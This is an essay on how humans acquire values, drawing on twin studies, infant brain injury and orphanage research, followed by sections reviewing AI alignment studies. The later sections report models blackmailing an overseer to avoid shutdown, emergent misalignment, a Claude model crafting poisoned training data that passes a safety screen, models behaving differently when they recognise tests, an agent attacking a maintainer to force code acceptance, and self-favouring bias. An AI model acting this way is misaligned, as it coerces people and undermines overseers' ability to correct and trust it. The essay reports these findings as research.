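Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that the heritability of values contradicts shard theory. If people inherit only a few crude, similar reward circuits, adults' values should differ mainly because their experiences differed. Heritability should be low and should fall as experience accumulates. But Miller cites a combined analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 49%. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He adds that brain scans show genetic influences all over the cortex, whereas Pope and Turner think most of the cortex is learned from scratch.

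The weak point is the assumption that everyone's reward circuits are much the same. Turner replied that he saw no reason why they couldn't differ between the sexes or change over a lifetime. Byrnes agrees that they change, citing the rise in sex drive at puberty.

Byrnes also offers an explanation for why heritability rises with age. Suppose Alice's inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she never hears any in her sheltered childhood. She won't be authoritarian as a child, but as an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is much more likely to come across ideas that suit her. People with similar inborn rewards could then develop similar values, so their genes would matter more as they got older.

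However, it is unclear whether the heritability of values rises with age. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study in which the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood. Kandler and colleagues expected a similar increase for authoritarianism and social dominance between the ages of 15 and 27, but found no significant change. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* (Garcia, Lundström and colleagues, 2013) found that the shared environment affected traits such as cooperativeness at 15, whereas earlier studies had found no such effect in adults. So the influence of the home may fade for some traits, even if genetic influence doesn't always increase.

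Turner also replies that mathematical skill is heritable, even though early humans had little use for it and evolution probably didn't build a circuit for it. Genes are more likely to affect general settings, such as how well certain brain regions learn or how their neurons first connect. Turner expects similar explanations for the heritability of people's biases. The brain scans don't count against him or Byrnes either, since both accept that genes lay out the cortex.

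Miller had a better objection, which doesn't depend on heritability. Turner had argued that the genome can't locate the concept of death in a brain to attach fear to it. Miller answered that it doesn't need to, because genetic variants spread if they make animals avoid death, however they do it. He added that nobody can trace how genes build a hand either. He thought Turner was mistaking a failure to imagine how evolution could do something for a limit on what it can do.

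Turner agreed that evolution had made people good at avoiding death, but doubted that it had done so with a circuit that responds to the *thought* of death. He imagined adult frogs learning that a certain undercurrent is deadly, although it gives no sign that a fixed circuit could detect. Evolution might be unable to make frogs fear the undercurrent, and biologists wouldn't notice the missing fear because they would be studying the fears that frogs do have. This is a fair criticism of the evidence Miller relies on, since a list of evolution's successes doesn't show what it couldn't do. But his example doesn't show that evolution couldn't produce a circuit that responds to thoughts of death.

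### Heritability and complexity

Neither side can use heritability to settle how complex the inborn machinery is. Write a person's concern for others as M + G + E. Here M is what the machinery common to everyone produces in an average life, G is how far this person's own genes move the result up or down, and E is how far their own experiences do. If G and E are independent, then

heritability = variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of E)

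M is the same for everybody, so it contributes no variance. Heritability would therefore be the same whether M took three lines of Byrnes's pseudocode to describe or three million.

A trait's heritability can differ greatly from how much genes specify it. Genes specify ten fingers through an intricate process, but the number of fingers a person has shows low heritability because most people with fewer than ten lost them in accidents. Coffee drinking is heritable partly because genes affect how fast the body breaks down caffeine, though nobody supposes that evolution built a drive to drink coffee.

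Heritability also depends on how much people's circumstances vary. If G has a variance of 4 and E a variance of 6, heritability is 40%. If schools and homes became more alike and the variance of E fell to 3, heritability would rise to 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, even though no one's genes had changed. Most twin studies take place within one country, so a culture that taught everyone to revere their ancestors would hardly affect the results. Twin studies therefore can't refute the view that people learn most of their values from culture. They mainly provide evidence about how sensitive the outcome is, and only for the range of genes and homes in the sample.

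### Brain injury in infancy

*Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) described two adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, before they were 16 months old. One, a woman of 20, was run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a man of 23, had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents and had well-adjusted siblings.

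The man at first seemed to have recovered completely. Anderson and colleagues report that he had mild trouble with his behaviour and with other children in his first years at school, and generally lacked motivation by the age of nine. As adults, the two patients did reasonably well on intelligence tests. But according to Greene and Haidt (2002), they lied, stole, neglected their children, were sometimes violent and showed no apparent remorse.

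*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* lists egocentricity, poor decisions and a lack of empathy among the usual effects of similar damage in adulthood. But people injured as adults generally still know what is right and can explain why. The two patients with early injuries, however, reasoned about moral questions at about the level of ten-year-olds, as *The Prefrontal Cortex and Moral Behavior* estimates. They mostly considered what would happen to themselves, such as whether they would be punished. Alexander feared that a child punished for stealing might learn to think this way and try to avoid getting caught.

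The difference between the two groups suggests that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral knowledge but not to keep it. People injured as adults can also know a value without fully holding it, because they keep much of their moral knowledge but it has less influence on what they do.

The injury may have destroyed machinery for morality, as a nativist might conclude, or it may have prevented moral learning by impairing a broader ability to learn from bad outcomes. The two patients also ignored the future consequences of their decisions in a gambling task, and their bodies didn't react normally when a punishment was coming. Someone who can't learn from bad outcomes will have trouble learning from a scolding. The patients learned language and facts normally, so the impairment didn't affect all learning.

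The greater harm from early injuries is surprising because young brains often recover better. Children who lose most of the left half of the brain in infancy usually still learn to speak. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes studies in which earlier damage led to milder problems with thinking but worse problems with social and moral reasoning. If a general learning process could acquire moral values with any healthy part of the cortex, other regions should have been able to take over from the damaged ones.

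Two patients are a very small sample, and doctors are more likely to hear about a child with such an injury if he gets into trouble. Other studies had similar findings, but their samples were also small. Doctors in Boston had already described two adults with early frontal damage whose moral development had stopped at an immature stage. A later series from Iowa found serious social problems after early prefrontal damage but not after early damage elsewhere in the brain, although some patients did better than others.

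In 2014, researchers gave moral questions to a small group of people with early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. The group approved of breaking rules and hurting people for their own benefit more often than others did. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, one of them thought it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss. People whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such selfish acts as often as healthy people did. This is the best confirmation so far of the contrast between early and adult damage reported in 1999.

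### Callous-unemotional traits

Some children with no known brain injury show little guilt or empathy and few deep emotions. Psychologists call these callous-unemotional traits, and children with high levels of them are more likely to be seriously antisocial and to become psychopathic adults. They tend to react less than other children to signs of fear or pain in others, and punishment has less effect on them. But they still want things, enjoy rewards and can be charming when it suits them.

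These children may lack a single component, such as the sympathy reward in Byrnes's theory. If they do, and they lose one group of values while keeping the others, then at least some values depend on separate inborn parts. The pattern partly fits this explanation. A boy who feels nothing when his brother cries has little to connect to the lesson that hitting is wrong, so Hoffman's method of pointing out the victim's feelings should work badly on him.

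The loss extends beyond sympathy for suffering. In 2017, Elizabeth O'Nions and her colleagues played recordings of laughter to boys with behaviour problems. Those who also had strong callous-unemotional traits were less inclined than other boys to join in. They may find company in general less rewarding, as well as other people's pain less upsetting.

Adoption research also suggests that there may be at least two inherited routes to callous-unemotional traits, one through too little fear and one through too little interest in people. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*, a review, puts the heritability of these traits at between 42% and 68%. It describes research on 561 adopted children and the biological mothers who hadn't raised them. Fearless mothers tended to have children who were fearless at 18 months and callous at 27 months. Mothers who showed little warmth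 or interest in other people also tended to have callous children, but not because the children were fearless.

The same research suggests that parents can block these routes. Very positive parenting by the adoptive mother reduced the risk that a fearless child would become callous. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, another review, reports that the more an adoptive mother praised and encouraged her child, the less the biological mother's callous or antisocial behaviour predicted the child's, with no link at high levels of encouragement.

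That is a large effect for an ordinary kindness, but the evidence has limits. At 27 months, "callous" means little more than seeming unaffectionate or unbothered by having done wrong. A cold child may also get less praise because he is hard to praise. Comparing identical twins helps a little, because genes can't explain the differences between them. In 2018, Rebecca Waller and her colleagues found that the twin who got less warmth from a parent tended to be more callous, though the parent might still have been responding to an existing difference.

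Warmth could work by strengthening whatever interest in people a child already has. According to *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience*, researchers think that warmth helps children form attachments and learn to recognise and respond to distress. But callous parents are probably worse at providing it. *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits* (Dotterer, Burt and colleagues, 2021), a study of 550 adolescent twins, found that cold and manipulative parents tended to be harsher and less warm. Their children can then both inherit the risk and get too little of the warmth that might protect them from it.

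### Romanian orphanages

Under Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's state institutions filled with children whose parents couldn't or wouldn't keep them. A few staff on rotating shifts looked after large groups, so a baby might spend most of the day alone in a cot and have no consistent caregiver.

Around 2001, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from such institutions. They randomly assigned half to foster families whom the project trained and paid, and left the rest in the usual care. The city had hardly any foster care at the time. Random assignment makes this the best evidence on what early care does, because the two groups should have had similar genes and histories. Many children in the second group later left the institutions, but the researchers kept comparing the groups as first assigned, so the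 true benefits of foster care may be larger than the measured ones.

At three and a half, about half of the foster group had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with less than a fifth of the children in usual care and about two thirds of local children who had always lived with their families. A year later, a stranger came to the door and invited each child to leave with him. Nearly half of the children in usual care went, compared with about a quarter of the foster group and hardly any of the local children.

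Children who walk off with strangers seem to want company as much as anyone does, but care less whose company it is. Their drive for company appears to have survived without the experience that normally directs it to particular people. Human attachment depends less on early timing than imprinting in geese does, since many of the foster children formed secure attachments after a year or two without any.

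The researchers measured callous-unemotional traits when the children were about twelve. Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits than children who hadn't. Boys in the foster group had fewer than boys in usual care, but foster care made no clear difference among girls. The benefit to boys seemed to come from caregivers responding when a child was upset, rather than from warmth in general. This fits the idea that children learn to care about distress partly by having someone care about theirs, but the researchers hadn't assigned caregivers' responsiveness at random. The foster group also had fewer problems such as aggression and rule-breaking, though foster care did much less for inattention.

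The English and Romanian Adoptees study, which Michael Rutter began and Edmund Sonuga-Barke later led, has followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania before the age of three and a half, and compared them with 52 children adopted within Britain. The children were not randomly assigned to adoption, but their lives changed more completely than those of the foster children in Bucharest.

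Children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees, even as adults. Those who had spent longer there had much higher rates of inattention, excessive friendliness to strangers, and social difficulties resembling autism, and these problems often lasted into their twenties. At eleven, they were also worse at working out what other people think and feel. Conduct problems at age six were not a distinctive result of deprivation. About a fifth of those who had spent longer in institutions had no serious problems at any age.

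In Bucharest, placement before the age of two made a secure attachment more likely, and the cutoff varied with the ability being measured, so six months isn't necessarily a biological deadline. Besides lacking affection, many children in the institutions were malnourished and had nothing to play with. However, lasting problems also appeared in British adoptees who had arrived at a healthy weight.

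### What value formation can withstand

Twin studies usually find that differences between homes matter little, whereas the Romanian studies found that a terrible institution can matter a great deal. These results are compatible if care matters mostly when there is too little of it. Suppose a child's attachments develop normally if she gets at least 20 units of attentive care a day, and suffer badly if she gets less. If nearly all the families in a twin study provide between 40 and 100 units, the study will find no effect of care on attachment, even though every child needs it.

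The threshold can't be the same for all children or all values. A child with a callous biological mother seems to benefit from encouragement that another child could do without. Parents' influence on their children's politics and criminal behaviour lasts into adulthood even in ordinary homes. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* describes a Swedish study of 18,070 adoptees, in which criminal behaviour in the biological family multiplied the odds of a conviction by about 1.5, and in the adoptive family by 1.3 to 1.4.

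The basic attachments and concerns that most people share seem robust across the normal range of genes and parenting, and several routes can lead to the same concern for others. This robustness has two known limits. The first is the loss of something that nearly every child gets, such as a regular caregiver. Care afterward can make up for much of that loss, especially if it starts early. The second is damage to the prefrontal cortex in infancy, where the outlook is worse. The two patients from 1999 had devoted parents but never learned what most children learn with much less help.

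## Whether complex formation makes values hard to instill

If damage to one region of the brain in infancy can keep a child from developing much of a conscience, a machine with no human brain at all may seem to have no chance of developing one. Written out, the argument is:

1. People get their values through an intricate process.
2. Only that process, or one much like it, produces such values.
3. The process is hard to copy.
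4. So such values are hard to instill in anything that isn't human.

The first premise is true of some parts of the process. The learning rules researchers have found are short. Byrnes guesses that the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines to describe, and childhood experience contains far more detail than either.

Whether the process is hard to copy depends on which part one has to copy. People have recorded a lot of their experience in books and on the internet, and text is easy to copy. The reward circuitry is harder to copy because nobody knows what lines of code would describe it. Length is not the obstacle, since five thousand lines would make a small program, and an ordinary web browser has millions.

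The second premise is the most doubtful. The same argument, applied to grammar, would have led to a false conclusion. Linguists still disagree about how much inborn structure children need to learn a language, yet language models (programs that learn to predict text) write grammatical English. The models learned from sentences people had already written. So a learner can sometimes copy a finished product without going through the process that first produced it.

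Values could be different from grammar, though, because someone can write beautifully about kindness without being kind, whereas anyone who always writes grammatically has mastered grammar.

### Understanding and caring

Bostrom had used the difficulty of computer vision to show how hard it would be to define moral terms in code. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, replied that vision is itself a central problem in AI, and one that Bostrom assumes engineers will solve. Davis expected them to make machines understand ethics too, because a machine needs that understanding to follow a story, and even to manipulate people well.

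Davis also suggested that designers use that understanding by choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine not to do anything those people would have "mostly seriously disapproved of". The people have to be dead so that the machine can't change their minds. Davis meant this only as a minimum standard, to stop a machine from killing or enslaving anyone, and noted that people acquire a moral sense partly in this way.

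In *Superintelligence 20*, one member of the reading group for Bostrom's book objected that the machine could rewrite the biographies. Another answered that the machine's goal should refer to the people themselves rather than to the books about them. That seems right, but someone still has to get the machine to adopt that goal.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a February 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that a machine, like Anthony the sociopath, could understand morality without adopting it. MIRI also doubted the comparison with vision. Anyone can see whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but people disagree about the right answers in ethics. A program that can't see is also less useful, while one with bad values may be just as powerful. And if engineers ask the machine itself for help, they need to know already that it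 will answer honestly.

MIRI is right that a machine can understand a value without caring about it, but training might be able to make it care by acting on what it already understands. Bostrom worried that if engineers try to instill a value too early, the machine can't represent it, and if they wait too long, it may be able to resist. Language models have made the timing easier than he feared. They form concepts such as honesty and betrayal while learning to predict text, before their developers give them any work to do. The developers can then train them further to change how those concepts affect the models' behavior, though how well this works is an empirical question.

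### Producing a value

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes, in about 30,000 words, the character that the company wants its Claude language models to have. It includes a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, and Claude models use it to write training examples for later models.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of this kind of training. They put models in fictional situations where a model could protect itself or its goals by doing something wrong. In one, the model reads emails showing that the man who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of text, which they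 measured in tokens (short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one).

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
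| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Examples of good conduct did little by themselves, even though they closely resembled the tests. Giving reasons helped far more, much as Hoffman thought it does with children.

The last row is the most relevant to the gap between understanding and caring. The model was trained only to give advice about other people's dilemmas, yet its own conduct improved, at least in these tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

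In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

Explanations can also determine which lesson a model takes from its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about the reasons for a behaviour, then gave both identical training in how to behave. The models generalised to different values. The child in Alexander's story could also draw different lessons when his parents punish him for stealing.

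Even the text about AI in a model's earliest training affects how it later behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of behaviour. They had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users' false beliefs. The agents could train a model for about half an hour on one processor, and could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. For each test, the researchers calculated

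share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 91% afterwards, its share of the possible improvement would be 0.51 ÷ 0.60 = 85%. The researchers then took the geometric mean of these shares across tests, so a method that produced no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals by experienced safety researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas, and their best proposal came much closer to the agents' best.

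About three quarters of the agents' methods used training examples that the small model had produced itself. This suggests the model could often already behave well, and training mainly made it do so more reliably. In another test, a Claude model trained an early version of a more capable model on about 2,400 examples. That version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model after its full training.

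Description length helps to explain why so little can be enough. To instill values, one only has to add what the learner doesn't already contain:

K(values) ≤ K(learner) + K(values | learner) + c

Here K(values | learner) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the values when given access to the learner. Suppose a language model has learned to portray a million different characters, and one of them has the values its developers want. Picking out that character takes only about 20 bits, even if a full description of it would be very long. Training examples are an inefficient way to convey 20 bits, but a few thousand might be enough. The million is made up, and the calculation doesn't apply if none of the characters has the right values. But it shows how values with a very long description could be easy to instill in a learner that already knows a lot about people.

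### Raising an AI like a child

Some people hope that an AI could acquire good values the way a child does, from kind treatment and good examples. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a little kindness and a few lectures on the golden rule won't give an AI human morality, because such treatment works only on a mind that already has the machinery to respond to it.

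A contributor to LessWrong argued that for a sufficiently capable AI, training matters more than design. Byrnes objected that putting a program in a child's surroundings doesn't guarantee it a child's upbringing. He gave the example of a chess program that wanders around a loving family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. He also pointed out that a program that learns only to predict what people say will learn that they say "I'm hungry" when they are hungry, but it won't learn to say so when it needs something itself. The contributor answered that the claim was about systems more like language models, and that their designers would need to guide them only lightly.

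Byrnes seems right that good surroundings aren't enough. But his objection applies only weakly to the methods above, because training a language model is very different from raising a child. A child's drives affect whether she comes to care about a lecture she hears, whereas training changes a model's connections directly, so the model doesn't need a prior wish to please its teachers. The advice Kutasov and colleagues used was fairly similar to lectures on the golden rule, and it worked well in their tests.

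Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that imitating a human trait isn't the same as having it, since an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. That is true of drunkenness because it requires alcohol. But if an actor played an honest man for the rest of his life, even when lying would benefit him and nobody could find out, honesty would have a lasting influence on his choices. He would then hold it as a value in the broad sense. The drunkenness example therefore doesn't show that models can't acquire values by imitation. To tell whether a model has done so, one has to find out whether the imitation lasts and extends to every situation.

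Byrnes also distrusts human intuitions about AI more generally, because nearly everyone has approval reward and takes its effects for granted. People find it natural for a learner who is treated well to accept correction, take pride in following rules and be glad when its values mature. Byrnes thinks none of this is natural for a machine that learns from ordinary rewards. If you secretly press a reward button whenever your robot follows a rule, he expects it to want you to see it following rules, but it could still break them when you aren't looking.

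On this view, future AIs that learn mainly from reward will lack approval reward unless programmers build it in, and nobody yet knows how. Language models behave somewhat as if they had it, because they imitate people who have it. Byrnes says he can't tell how well this behavior will hold up as the models become more powerful, and he doesn't expect them to develop into AI with fully human-level abilities.

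One reader suggested that approval reward may not need a special mechanism. When a situation is too complicated to work out, asking what your community would approve of is a sensible shortcut that any intelligent agent might discover. However, an agent that used the shortcut only because it was useful should drop it whenever breaking a norm was clearly safe and advantageous. Most people don't, and Byrnes is trying to explain why.

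Byrnes's argument supports a narrower version of the second premise, namely that a machine whose wants come entirely from reward needs suitable rewards to acquire human values. That is plausible, and the experiments with language models don't refute it. Those experiments are reassuring about future systems only to the extent that the systems still get their values from human text, so they will be less reassuring if developers rely more on rewards for completing tasks.

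### Making it last

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues trained language models to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. According to the abstract quoted by Willison (2025), in conversations unrelated to code the models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

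In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans said that models that learned to write secure code showed no such change, and that models that learned to write insecure code for users who had asked for it and explained why hardly changed either. So the effect seems to depend less on the code than on what it implies about the character of someone who would write it. Someone who gives a beginner code with hidden security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who supplies insecure code for a computer security class isn't.

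*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports a stronger effect with three other sets of training data. The models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, compared with 6% in earlier work on small models, and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 69%. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. But some of what researchers count as misalignment may be something less worrying. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a model that, after training on fiction, answered serious questions in the style of a story.

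OpenAI found an internal pattern that becomes more active when this kind of misalignment appears, and could make a model more aligned by turning the pattern down or less aligned by turning it up. Its researchers also found that, on their tests, about 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had produced.

This fits the idea that training selects among characters a model has already learned. It also explains why values that are easy to instill can be easy to lose, because if 20 bits are enough to pick out a good character, another 20 may pick out a bad one. In an interview with Qureshi, Evans suggested that, conversely, narrow training in good conduct could make a model better in general.

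Developers can't always keep harmful examples out of the training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model try to write data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. After enough attempts, the Claude model succeeded.

People's values seem more stable than those of trained models. A programmer who spent a month writing bad code for a dishonest client might become more cynical, but wouldn't usually start to favour enslaving humanity. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody can directly adjust the connections in a programmer's brain. But if Byrnes is right, people's inborn drives also keep rewarding sympathy and approval throughout life, so people can relearn a value that has started to fade. Most trained models lack this advantage. In that case, the complex inborn part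 of human value formation may matter more for keeping values than for producing them.

The evidence on whether trained values last is thin. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further reinforcement learning, and that the models kept improving. But that training targeted harmlessness, so it presumably rewarded much the same conduct. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive long training on other tasks. A better test would instill honesty in a model, reward it for months on work where small lies raise its score, and then measure how much honesty remains.

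### Checking that it is there

Kochanska could test a child's conscience by having the mother leave the room. This is harder with a language model, because the model may recognise the test. Anthropic had AI auditors question ten models in simulated situations, and found that the models were less likely to notice the test when the situations were more realistic. A good result in an unrealistic test may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it notices it is being tested.

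Training a model on situations similar to a test can also make the test result meaningless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models trained on broader material. It had learned to comply in one kind of situation without learning the more general value, and the test could no longer detect that.

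Broader audits show progress. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and uses an AI auditor to press models to break them. Claude Sonnet 4 broke rules in 15.0% of cases. Sonnet 4.6, which was trained on the constitution, did so in 2.0%. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of the constitution alone. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that Claude still sometimes used fabricated data, and that some of its rules conflicted, as when someone instructed it to lie.

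Researchers who look for serious misconduct by AI models still find it. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) found examples in simulations with models from six developers, including its own. It also described a case outside the laboratory in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it.

Some failures are much less obvious. Evans's group asked Claude how likely an AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not to users who mentioned Google or OpenAI. This bias appeared only when the researchers compared answers to different users.

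A model that passes every test may still fail occasionally in use. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below 1 in 1,000. If it handled a million such situations a day, it could still fail hundreds of times daily. This also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure if the model can recognise when it is being tested.

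How hard it is to check values depends more on how complex they are than on how they formed. Someone who wants to test 205 rules for conflicts has 20,910 pairs to consider, before looking at conflicts among three or more. That number is the same however the rules were learned. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that training may have failed to instill the values it describes. It tells Claude to put human oversight ahead of even its own ethical judgement for now, because training may have left flaws in its values that nobody has found.
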